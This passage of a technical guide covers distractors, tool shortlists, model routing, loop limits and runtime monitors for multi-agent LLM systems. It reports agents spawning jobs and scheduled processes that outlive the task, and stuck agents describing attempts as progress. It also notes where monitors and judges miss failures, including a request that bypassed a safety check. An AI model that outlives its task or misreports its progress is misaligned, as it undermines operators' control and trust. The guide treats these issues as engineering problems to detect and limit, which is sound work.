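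Removing some of the distractors later helps mainly by shortening the context. Gao and colleagues started with contexts of 131,000 tokens and removed either hard distractors or random passages. Accuracy improved about equally in both cases down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors worked better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the distractors. These tests used two small models, but *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that the most confusable distractor causes the failure.

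Text on a different topic can also interfere with a model's answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much it draws on each piece of its input, attended to irrelevant sentences and lowered the score of the right answer. This happened whether the sentence was about the same country as the question, another country or physics.

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to tasks from 11 datasets:

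| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat history | Misleading text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

The scores are harmonic means, which fall sharply if a model does badly on even one dataset. Misleading text lowered Gemini's ordinary average from 80 to 57. The effect varied widely by task. Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics but from 74.8 to 25.2 on a simulated retail service desk.

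Lee and colleagues gave the models tools and let them plan in several steps. The resulting agents scored higher than the plain models on clean tasks, but lower when the tasks included irrelevant text. The agents treated whatever their tools returned as reliable, and false ideas from one step reappeared in later ones.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text barely helps. When a small Qwen model faced misleading text, better prompts raised its average score from 24.6 to 25.0, while training that rewarded it for finding the useful information raised it to 33.4. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose scores fell by 30% to 40% when its developers added irrelevant documents, but by only 10% after they trained it on such cases. Most teams can't retrain the models they use, so they have to control what enters the context.

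With newer models, the damage can be harder to see. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and found that irrelevant text changed individual answers in ways that average accuracy didn't show. If a long chat history makes 40 of the example team's right answers wrong and 40 of its wrong answers right, the daily score stays the same. Operators therefore need to compare results task by task, and to do two runs without the added text to see how many answers change by chance.

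### Irrelevant options that change the choice

If an agent prefers offer A to offer B, adding a worse offer C shouldn't change that. With people it sometimes does, which is called the decoy effect. For example, someone may hesitate between a $40 plan with two features and a $60 plan with four. Adding a $65 plan with three features makes the $60 plan look better, because it has more features than the new plan and costs less.

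The order and number of options can also distort a choice. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents bought meals and building work from businesses' agents. They tested the effects of order and number but not of decoys.

The buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, often without waiting for another. The order of the search results mattered much less. Among three identical businesses, the strongest models chose each about equally often, though one small model chose the third 57% to 67% of the time.

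More search results led to worse purchases. Bansal and colleagues measured welfare, the value customers received minus what they paid. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many results they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer lists led some agents to contact poorly suited businesses and accept their early offers.

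An orchestrator that reads its members' answers as they arrive could have the same bias toward the fastest member. It can avoid this by waiting for all the answers or a deadline, then comparing them together in random order. Repeating the comparison in a different order shows whether order matters. Operators can test for decoys by removing the lowest-ranked option and asking again. If the choice among the others changes often, and more often than when they repeat the original question, the removed option was distorting it.

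### How much a shortlist helps

Suppose a list contains the right candidate and 100 irrelevant ones, each with an independent 1% chance of beating it. The right one wins only if it beats them all, which happens 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. A filter now shortens the list to ten, and the shortlist contains the right candidate 95% of the time. With only nine rivals left, the right one wins 0.95 × 0.99⁹ = 87% of the time. For a shortlist of *K* candidates that contains the right one with probability *r*, where each rival beats it with probability *q*, the formula is:

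P(right choice) = *r* × (1 − *q*)ᴷ⁻¹

Real shortlists do worse because a filter keeps the candidates that resemble the request, and those are also the ones a model is most likely to pick by mistake. Suppose nine of the 100 irrelevant candidates are near-duplicates that each have a 7% chance of winning, while the other 91 each have a 0.4% chance. The average is still about 1%, and the right candidate wins 36% of the time from the full list. But if the shortlist keeps the nine near-duplicates, the right candidate wins only 0.95 × 0.93⁹ = 49% of the time, rather than 87%.

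The ToolBench results fit this explanation. The model was right 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% of the time with 640. If all tools were equally easy to confuse, it would have been right about 3% of the time with 640, so most of the added tools must have been nearly harmless. On Alibaba Cloud's catalogue of 3,616 tools, Li and colleagues used a shortlist of 15 that contained the right tool 98.2% of the time. The model picked the right tool 81.6% of the time, so it chose wrongly in about 17% of the cases where that tool was on the shortlist.

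A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right candidate but makes the choice harder. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests with a catalogue of 370 functions:

| Tools shown | List contains the right tool | Right choice when it does | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
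| 2.2 on average, adjusted to each request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The list of five did best overall, but it beat the adjusted list by only about two requests. The third column makes the shorter lists look better than they are, because they contain the right tool mainly when the request is easy. On the 23 requests where the search ranked the right tool second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 61% of the time from the list of five. It chose correctly about 48% of the time from the adjusted list, because the right tool was often missing.

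Much longer lists can cost more than they gain. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), going from 10 to 100 items brought the chance of including a relevant one close to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. Repantis and colleagues therefore compare a filter with random selection:

bits over random = log₂(share of lists with the right candidate / share expected by chance)

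Each bit represents a doubling of the chance of including the right candidate, compared with a random list of the same length. In the example with 101 candidates, the shortlist of ten scores 3.3 bits. A list of 50 that contains the right candidate 99% of the time scores only 1 bit, because a random list of 50 would contain it about half the time.

### Designing the filter

Large catalogues usually need two-stage retrieval, in which a lightweight search produces a shortlist and a model makes the final choice. Li and colleagues combined a search by meaning with a search for matching words. Their shortlists contained the right tool 98.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for meaning alone and 67.7% for matching words alone. In a test with 372 tools, a shortlist of 15 reduced the average token use per request from 506,000 to 21,000 and the time from 56 seconds to 6.

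A search for similar text can miss tools that the task needs only indirectly. A customer who asks for a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, may first need a network to put it in. In the large catalogue, the search found all such prerequisites for only 24.5% of requests. Li and colleagues solved this by working out in advance which tools depend on which and adding the missing ones to the shortlist.

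A fixed-length shortlist contains candidates even when none of them fit. A relevance threshold admits only candidates that score high enough, and a "none of these" option lets the model reject the whole list. Repantis and colleagues required Claude to pick exactly one tool, so it was always wrong on the 16% of requests where the list of five lacked the right one. Choosing "none of these" should start a wider search rather than end the task, because a model may also reject a list that contains the right tool.

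The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The example team's router currently misses one tax question a day and sends the specialist 49 irrelevant ones. A stricter threshold might miss four and send about 10 irrelevant ones. In the earlier tax example, the specialist is right 90% of the time and the searchers 50%, so each missed question loses 0.4 right answers on average. The stricter threshold would therefore lose 1.2 more right answers a day and avoid 39 needless calls. Judged on accuracy alone, it is worthwhile only if a needless call spoils the answer more than about 3% of the time.

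Both the search and the model depend on how well the descriptions are written. Anthropic contrasts a tool described only as "Execute order query" with one whose description lists what it can search by and what it returns. In *Dynamic ReAct* (2025), adding context to the tool descriptions before indexing them improved retrieval accuracy by 50%. Requests can also contain too little information. When users entered only an identification number, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the request to say what kind of object the number referred to. With rules taken from the tool descriptions, this raised the share of shortlists with the right tool from 80.8% to 99.7%. A member's description should also say what the member doesn't do. For example, the tax specialist's could say that it handles tax rates and filing deadlines but not registration fees.

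Loading tools on demand keeps most tool descriptions out of the context until the model searches for them. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less because it was already more accurate with the full list, so a team should repeat the comparison with its current model. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and says that loading on demand helps less with fewer than ten tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses a similar design that lets the agent search for tools at each step rather than only at the start.

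An agent can also try out tools without filling its main context. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes a method in which separate branches find and run tools from a catalogue of 1,897, and the main agent adopts only selected results. On one benchmark, the method succeeded at least as often as an earlier one that investigates candidates one at a time, and it used less than half as many input tokens.

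The same idea applies to what tools and members return. To find out who exceeded a travel budget, an agent might read more than 2,000 expense items. Anthropic instead has the model write a program that adds them up, so that only the names of the two or three people over budget enter its context. On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%, and accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* applies the method to web pages.

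A program suits exact operations such as sums and date filters, while findings in prose need a written summary. Either can leave out something that matters later, so members should save their full output where the orchestrator and the checker can look it up.

### Choosing between models

Some routers choose between models rather than tools or members. They are meant to save money by sending easy queries to cheap models and hard ones to expensive ones. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (October 2026), Wang, White and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries, ranging from programming to office work.

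They compared each one with a router that ignored the query and picked at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made the total cost the same. None of the commercial routers beat it, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. Only one was not significantly worse, and Wang and colleagues had fitted that one to their own training data. They found four faults:

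| Fault | What the router does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty blindness | It takes little account of how hard a query is | The correlation between difficulty and the strength of the chosen model was never above 0.20 |
| Length reversal | It favors expensive models for queries with short answers, which tend to be easier | Significant in 5 of 14 settings |
| Semantic matching | It sends nearly all queries of one type to one model, whether they are easy or hard | Found in most of the routers |
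| Roster suboptimality | It chooses among too many inferior models or lacks the best ones | A well-chosen pair came within one percentage point of the best larger roster |

The usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy for a given cost, rewards the first three faults. Suppose a model of ability *θ* answers a query of difficulty *d* correctly with probability σ(*θ* − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gain from using a strong model instead of a weak one is:

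gain = σ(*θ*(strong) − *d*) − σ(*θ*(weak) − *d*)

If the strong model has an ability of 3 and the weak model has an ability of 1, the strong model's accuracy is 46 percentage points higher at a difficulty of 2 but only 4 points higher at a difficulty of 6, where both models usually fail. A router that maximizes accuracy therefore gains little by sending the hardest queries to the strong model.

It also does well by using the strong model where answers are short and therefore cheap. In one test, sending the 20% of queries with the shortest answers to the strong model cost 1.5% as much as sending the hardest 20%, and accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower. Query type is easier to recognize than difficulty and partly predicts answer length, so routing by type scores well too.

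Wang and colleagues then built a router that avoids the first three faults and gave it a well-chosen pair of models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. Its accuracy was within noise of random routing between the two. Even a router given the true difficulty of every query did no better. Opus 5 was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate overall than Flash, which cost 96% less, so any router had little to gain.

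A team should choose its models before it considers a router. Often one good model or a pair will be enough. A more complex router has to beat a random mix of the best pair at the same cost, which is easy to test. If it can't, it only adds another component that can fail, and it may stop using some models without anyone noticing.

The study is limited to single queries from benchmarks, and its routers saw no tool descriptions. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) view routing more favorably in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, concluding that well-designed routing can beat the best single model by using the models' different strengths. Wang and colleagues found such differences weak among the 26 models they tested, though the differences mattered more in an older set.

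The survey also covers model cascading, in which a cheap model answers first and the system turns to a stronger one only if the answer looks inadequate. This may work better than routing in advance, because the answer can reveal a difficulty that the query did not.

It still makes sense to send tax questions to the example team's tax specialist. The specialist does better on them because it has documents that the searchers lack, and a router can usually recognize a tax question from its topic. Predicting which of several general-purpose models will answer a question correctly is much harder.

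## Bounding feedback loops

Choosing the wrong tool or member once wastes a call. If the system responds to the bad result by making the same choice again, it can keep wasting calls until something outside the loop stops it. But agents also do much of their useful work in loops, improving a draft or a search by acting, reading the result and acting again. Limits therefore have to stop loops that make no progress without cutting off long tasks that are going well.

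### Kinds of loop

Step repetition was the most common failure mode in the MAST data, but a system can repeat itself in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern in the record.

| Loop | What happens | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged retry | A member repeats a call without changing it | The same tool, arguments and result |
| Endless revision | A checker rejects a draft, and the worker returns it with the same fault | The same objection in every round |
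| Circular delegation | A member passes a task on, and it comes back through others | One member receives the same task twice, with no new findings in between |
| Runaway spawning | Subagents create further subagents | New jobs appear faster than the system finishes old ones |
| Mutual reinforcement | Members treat one another's statements as evidence | Confidence rises while the number of sources stays the same |

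*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that kept retrying the same call to read a file that didn't exist. A loop can also consist of successful calls, which a rule that counts errors would miss. In a case reported in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a simple query that should have taken a few hundred tokens took millions and cost several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching the same file in full.

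Agents can also keep talking to no purpose. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers got two agents to relay each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so this is weak evidence that agents keep talking on their own. The exchange also used only about 60,000 tokens, or less than 7,000 a day, so a long loop doesn't necessarily use many tokens.

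Mutual reinforcement is the hardest loop to notice because it ends in agreement. Suppose searcher C, which is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), reports a fee. Searcher B reads C's finding and repeats it. If the orchestrator counts B's message as independent evidence of the same quality, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If searcher A repeats it too, they become 64 to 1, or 98%. The probability that the fee is correct is still 80%. A limit on rounds doesn't prevent this, because it can all happen in a single round. Every finding should carry a reference to its original source, so that the orchestrator can count sources rather than messages.

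### How fast loops grow

Suppose each job creates *m* further jobs on average. Those jobs create *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is less than 1, the expected total is:

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

If each job creates an average of 0.9 new jobs, the expected total is ten jobs, including the first. At an average of 0.95 the total is 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. Close to 1, a small change to a prompt can therefore multiply the number of jobs. At 1.1 the expected total grows without limit and passes 1,200 within 50 generations.

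Individual tasks can differ from these averages. If the number of new jobs follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for independent chance events, the total at 0.9 has a standard deviation of 30, three times its average. At 1.1, about 82% of tasks still end by chance, and the other 18% never end. Ten test runs would all end by themselves about 14% of the time, so a short test can miss runaway spawning.

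Retries multiply when several layers each have their own. Suppose a search tool tries a website up to three times, a searcher calls the tool up to three times, and the orchestrator assigns the search up to three times. If the website is down, it receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If requests instead fail at random 20% of the time, it receives about 1.25 on average. The problem is therefore hard to notice until a service is already failing. Allowing retries in only one layer keeps the maximum at three.

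Each round can also use more tokens than the last, because the agent rereads a growing history. If every round adds *a* tokens and each call reads everything so far, *n* rounds use *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a round, 10 rounds use 55,000 tokens and 50 rounds use 1,275,000.

*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) measured three loops over 50 rounds each:

| Loop | Total tokens | Pattern |
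|---|---|---|
| An agent criticizes and rewrites its own work | 1,333,546 | 6,976 in the first 5 rounds together, then up to the context limit of 32,768 per call from round 15 |
| Two workers, a supervisor and an auditor redo rejected work | 866,520 | Between 9,393 and 70,666 per round |
| Equal members keep reactivating one another | 304,447 | Between 5,023 and 7,251 per round |

A short trial can greatly underestimate how many tokens a loop will use. The first five rounds of self-criticism used only about 0.5% of the tokens that 50 rounds used. The context limit also limited token use, and a model with a larger context could have used far more. The totals can't be used to rank the structures or estimate how often loops occur, because the tasks differed and were designed to keep the loops running.

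### Finding unbounded loops in code

Operators can find some loops before they run the system. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a path that can repeatedly trigger costly actions, or keep adding to the system's stored state, without an effective stopping bound. They built a tool, IAL-Scan, that looks for such paths in a program's code without running it:

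1. It translates the code into a common description that records model and tool calls, stored information, exits, limits, and whatever decides whether to continue. This is necessary because the same loop can be an ordinary programming loop in one framework and a connection between two workflow steps in another.
2. It turns the description into a graph, the Agentic Loop Dependence Graph. The nodes include costly calls, growing data and the points that control repetition, and the edges show how execution can move between them.
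3. It finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another, since execution can return to its starting point within such a group. It keeps a group only if an agent can enter it and if it contains agent actions, costly calls or growing data.
4. It determines what controls the repetition, such as a fixed rule, a model's output, a tool's result or an error.
5. It checks whether a limit constrains the whole repeated path.
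6. A language model removes doubtful candidates, and people review the rest.

The fifth step is to distinguish a bound from an exit. In the Bisheng project, a program calls a model, adds any web search request to the message history, and calls the model again. This loop has an exit, because it ends when the model stops requesting tools, but it has no bound, because nothing guarantees that the model will stop. The code also contains a break command, but it only leaves a smaller loop inside the main one.

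A limit on an inner loop does not bound the loop around it. Suppose an evaluator can send work back to an agent that may take at most ten turns per attempt. Each attempt ends within ten turns, but the evaluator can order any number of attempts. Hou and colleagues count the outer loop as unbounded unless a limit covers it too.

Many of the loops they found began as sensible attempts to handle errors. An assistant in NVIDIA's published example projects responds to an empty answer by adding a request for "a real output" and prompting the model again, with no limit on attempts. LiteRAG, another project, keeps requesting a plan until it can parse one, and discards the error after each failure. If the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, neither the model nor the operators receive the error message that would explain it.

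IAL-Scan found 340 candidates in 264 of 6,549 repositories. The language model reduced them to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six had a working limit that the tool missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
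| Workflow loops without an effective bound | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a bound | 7 |
| Loops through delegation, evaluators or the program that runs the agents | 5 |

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but this is not an estimate of how common endless loops are, because the tool analyzes only Python code built with one of eight frameworks and the sample contains only public projects. The tool also excludes loops that make no progress because of what the agents write rather than a fault in the code. For example, it would not flag a checker and a worker that argue without making progress until they reach their limit.

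The search for missed cases was also limited. Two other methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, but Hou and colleagues ran these methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the remaining 6,285. However, a confirmed failure means only that reviewers found no effective limit in the code, not that the loop ever ran out of control. The true rate of runaway loops could therefore be higher or lower than 0.7%.

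IAL-Scan is still a useful check before release. It used about 4,200 tokens per project, while a general coding agent used about 142,000 and found 50 of the 68 failures. This comparison favors IAL-Scan because the 68 are the failures it found. Two repeat runs of IAL-Scan found the same 340 candidates, but the language model's filtering kept only 64 of the 68 failures in one run and 60 in the other. A clean scan therefore doesn't replace limits in the running system.

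### A budget for the whole team

A cap on each member can miss a loop between two of them. One remedy for searcher C's outdated fee was to tell C to confirm the date of its sources. If the official page has no date, the checker rejects the draft, the orchestrator sends C to search again, and C returns with the same page.

Each agent may make ten model calls per assignment. In every round, C makes four, the orchestrator two and the checker one. All three stay below their caps, and each new assignment resets the count. After 100 rounds, the team has made 700 calls without reaching any limit. A budget of 40 calls for the whole task would end the loop in the sixth round.

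Capping each member's calls over the whole task would also stop the loop eventually, but the total would grow with the size of the team. *POIROT* allows each agent eight model calls, which adds up to 24 for its team of three and 96 for its team of twelve. The example team should use both a team budget, to bound loops between members, and a cap on each member, to stop any one of them from using up the whole budget.

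The budget has to apply to the whole task rather than to each run. Subagents draw on what remains instead of receiving new budgets, every retry counts against the total, and a restart doesn't reset it. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide default budgets and carry them along the whole feedback path, so developers don't have to remember to set a limit at each step. They also recommend limiting the size of the message history, which can fill the context before the agents reach their turn limit.

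*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes how token accounts can enforce such a budget. Each subtask has its own account, and every call passes through a gateway. Before sending a call, the system estimates its full token use, and afterwards it records the actual use.

When members work in parallel, the gateway has to reserve tokens before each call to keep them within a shared budget. Suppose 10,000 tokens remain and three searchers each want to make a call that needs 6,000. If each searcher only checks the balance, all three calls go out and use 18,000 tokens. If the gateway sets aside the estimated amount before sending each call, only one goes out. The estimate has to include the longest answer the model may give, because nobody knows the actual length in advance.

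A tool may use no tokens while it runs, so *Bounded Autonomy* sets separate limits on the number of tool calls, how long they take and how much text they return. Paid services also need a spending limit. Pogorelec (2026) describes an extreme case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an article about *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security company. If the example team normally spends $0.50 on a task, $50,000 would pay for 100 days of work. A hard limit of $5 per task would leave room for unusually long questions and stop a runaway task at 1% of a normal day's spending.

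### Limits on spawning and delegation

A team budget limits the total resources subagents use but doesn't stop them from using those resources to create more subagents. If every agent creates three others, one level of spawning gives four agents in total, two levels give 13, and four levels give 121. The program can easily limit depth by assigning each new agent its parent's level plus one and refusing to create agents beyond a fixed level. It also has to limit how many subagents each agent can create, since Anthropic's early system started 50 for a simple query with only one level of spawning.

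Circular delegation needs a similar rule. Each task can carry a list of the members that have already held it, and the program can refuse to return it to one of them unless someone has added a finding since that member last held it. This exception is needed because a searcher often has to correct its own work after the checker has seen it.

Some processes continue after the agents finish. In *Agents of Chaos*, a request to monitor something left two endless loops of system commands running, and a request to relay messages created a scheduled job with no end date. A token budget doesn't limit such processes if they run without calling a model. Operators should count them as spawned jobs and give each an expiry time.

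### Detecting repetition

Detecting repetition can stop a loop much earlier than a budget, which stops it only once the budget is used up. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the name and arguments of every tool call. It compares the hashes of the last 20 calls and catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. The agent first gets a warning. If it makes the same call again, the system pauses and asks the user whether to continue. The developers added this check because limits on the number of steps were too coarse to catch the pattern.

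Repeating a call is sometimes correct. A programmer reruns the same tests after every change, and an agent waiting for a file has to check for it more than once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that would flag both cases, because it reports a loop as soon as two identical actions occur within a set number of steps. Including each call's result in its fingerprint solves the problem for the tests, because their results change when the code does, but waiting still needs its own time limit.

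In a team, the window also has to be long enough to contain a full round. If a round takes 25 calls and each call in it is different, a window of 20 never contains the same call twice, even if the team repeats the round forever. Comparing the shared state at the end of each round is therefore better. For the example team, this state should include the draft, the sources, the open tasks and the checker's objections, but not times or message numbers, which would make every state look new.

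In the loop over the undated page, the source and the objection are the same after every round, so the program can detect the repetition after the second round. But this works only if the state is exactly the same. If the checker rewords its objection or C rewrites its finding, the fingerprint changes even though the team is no closer to an answer.

### Testing for progress

A progress test checks whether a round has changed something that matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating an agent as stuck if its state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. A stricter test uses a measure that rewording can't change, such as the number of passing tests, new sources or unresolved objections. The example team's checker can give each objection a category and list the missing evidence, so that a program can check whether the team has resolved it. Agents' own reports of progress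 are poor evidence, since a stuck agent may still describe each attempt as an improvement.

The test can also halt productive work, because difficult tasks often go several rounds without visible progress. Suppose a ten-round task has a 60% chance of making measurable progress in each round, independent of the other rounds. A rule that halts the task after three rounds in a row without progress would stop it 31% of the time. Waiting for five such rounds would reduce this to 4% but would let a real loop run for two more rounds.

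A system can keep the early test if failing it leads to a change of approach rather than a halt. After three rounds without progress, the orchestrator might give the search to a member that runs on a different model or ask the customer for the missing information. It would halt the task only if this didn't help. The change of approach has to count toward the same budget, or it becomes another way to keep the loop going.

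### When the budget runs out

A system needs to define what happens when an agent reaches a limit, or the program around the agents may return an empty answer or an unfinished draft. When an agent in *POIROT* has made eight calls without voting, the orchestrator tells it to give its final answer immediately. This works for a vote, where the team needs an answer from every agent. It is riskier when a customer will act on the answer, because a forced guess looks the same as a finding the team has confirmed.

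*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that when an agent can't finish, it should explain what it has done and why it stopped, suggest what the user could do next, and save its state so that someone can resume the work. In the example, the team would report that it found a $45 fee on an undated official page and suggest that the customer confirm it with the registration office. Writing this report takes at least one more call, so a budget of 40 calls should reserve two or three for it.

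The record should also state why the run ended. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a run can end in four ways:

- The agent reports success or failure through a completion tool.
- It replies with text and makes no further tool calls.
- It fails to recover from an error three times in a row.
- It reaches the limit on steps.

If the operators record all four as "finished", they can't tell whether a limit is stopping loops or cutting off useful work. They also have to check what happens to the task next, because if a queue automatically restarts every task that ended without an answer, the limit becomes one step in a larger loop.

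### Setting the limit

A cap that is too low can waste more calls than the loops it stops. Suppose that 950 of the example team's 1,000 daily tasks need no more than 20 calls, 35 need between 21 and 40, and 10 need between 41 and 60. The other five are endless loops. If the team can't use the partial work from a halted task, the daily waste is:

| Cap per task | Honest tasks halted | Calls wasted on them | Calls wasted on loops | Total wasted |
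|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The cap of 20 wastes as many calls as the cap of 200 and leaves 45 customers without a complete answer. The budget of 40 in the earlier example stops the loop over the undated page but cuts off ten legitimate tasks a day, so a budget of 60 would be better for this team.

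The harm may also be concentrated in one kind of task. If 15 of the 20 daily tax questions are among the long ones, a cap of 20 halts three-quarters of the tax specialist's work, while the team's overall completion rate falls by only 4.5 percentage points. A separate, higher budget for tax questions avoids this without raising the budget for every other task.

Operators can choose a cap from records of how many calls successful tasks needed, but they have to collect those records under a much higher cap. Under a cap of 20, the records will show no successful task with more than 20 calls, so the cap will appear high enough. Operators should repeat the measurement after changing a model or a prompt, since either can change how many calls a task needs.

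## Monitoring a running system

Limits stop a run that goes on too long, but many bad runs end on time with a wrong answer that looks right. To detect these, operators need a monitor, a program or model that reads the system's record during the run and raises an alarm when there are signs of failure.

### What to record

Monitoring needs the same complete record as diagnosis, but a program must be able to search it while the run continues. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* uses a fixed set of fields for each kind of event. For a message, it records the sender, recipient, channel and an identifying number. For a tool call, it records the tool and its arguments, and for a model call, the provider, model and request number. Because the field names are fixed, a program can count how many messages searcher A sent today or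 how often the checker called a certain tool.

The tool's traces contain only a short preview of each message and a hash of the full text. A monitor can use the hash to detect that a message changed in transit, but it needs the full text to check the message's claims.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, found that existing tools usually record calls and their cost but not why an agent retried, why it failed or how good its output was. They also ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the pattern of which agents interacted stayed stable, but the order of calls varied. A monitor that requires calls in an exact order will therefore flag many healthy runs.

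Some failures occur in the interactions between agents, even when each agent looks normal. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends also recording lost messages, conflicting instructions and handovers that time out.

### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per member | Failed calls and rejected drafts | Wrong answers that nobody rejects |
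| Cost per member | Loops and overlong contexts | Wrong answers that cost the usual amount |
| Message volume | Endless conversations and lost messages | Whether the messages are true |
| Repetition | A stuck member | Loops in which the wording changes |
| Disagreement | That at least one member is wrong | Which one, and any error they share |
| Unsupported claims | Figures that no source contains | Figures copied from an outdated source |
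| Missing fields | Incomplete messages | Complete messages with false content |
| Outcomes checked against the world | Whether the answer was right | Failures on tasks that nobody checks, or not until later |

Only the last signal measures what the customer cares about. When searcher C reported last year's $35 fee, its error rate and cost were normal, and no message was missing or repeated. Searchers A and B found no fee, so neither result conflicted with C's. The claim had a source, and every field was filled in. To find the error, someone had to compare the answer with the registration office's current fee. The operators should check a sample of answers this way every week, even though the results come too late to stop those runs.

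Missing fields are worth checking for because they are easy to detect and otherwise tend to cause silent failures, as the experiments with partly lost messages showed. Run time is a noisier signal. In *Observability and Fault Injection*, a one-second delay before a single model call lengthened runs of the ChatDev programming system by an average of 48 seconds, but a median of only 14 seconds. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains part of the difference.

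A signal can also be in the record without anyone recognizing it. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems and collected 250 faulty runs. A failed tool leaves an error status, and a loop leaves identical calls. But a call to the wrong tool or a corrupted result often looks normal unless compared with a clean run of the same task, which is rarely available for a live system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading one run at a time, identified the right type of fault in only 24.8% of cases and almost never recognized that a request had bypassed a safety check.

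### Rules, statistics and judges

| Detector | How it works | Cost and delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | A program tests a fixed condition | Almost free, and immediate | Any failure that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Statistical anomaly detector | It learns what healthy runs look like and flags deviations | Less than a second per check, but it may need several steps of evidence | Plausible false content, and healthy tasks that are rare |
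| Model-based judge | A language model reads the run and gives a verdict | Usually seconds per call, plus tokens | Errors the judge would make itself |

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared rule-based and statistical monitoring on the same single-agent runs. One rule, which recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, caught 60% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. A second rule checked that the agent had made every call the task required, and together the two rules caught 96% of the failures. A statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%).

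Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in these runs, which gave the rules an advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged rules still caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. But these tasks had a total that a program could recalculate and a known list of required calls, and few questions from the example team's customers have both.

Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. It caught 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. It detected all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted text had entered the context. The statistical monitor detected all the corrupted-text cases on the same set of tasks, so the two can complement each other.

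The statistical monitor performed much worse outside the conditions it was calibrated on. When Dubey calibrated it on agents running a Qwen model and then applied it to agents running a Llama model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. In a small test without injected errors, it caught one of three runs with made-up figures, and it flagged 36% of healthy runs even after recalibration. A five-line program that checked whether a run had produced a final answer caught all seven runs that had stopped without one. Operators should therefore write simple rules like this one first.

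### Three published monitors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model as a judge. After every step, it reads the run so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the decisive error, the member responsible and the reason. They first trained the judge on pairs of records that differed by one step, one ending just before the error and the other just after it. They then rewarded it for correctly identifying the step and the member responsible.

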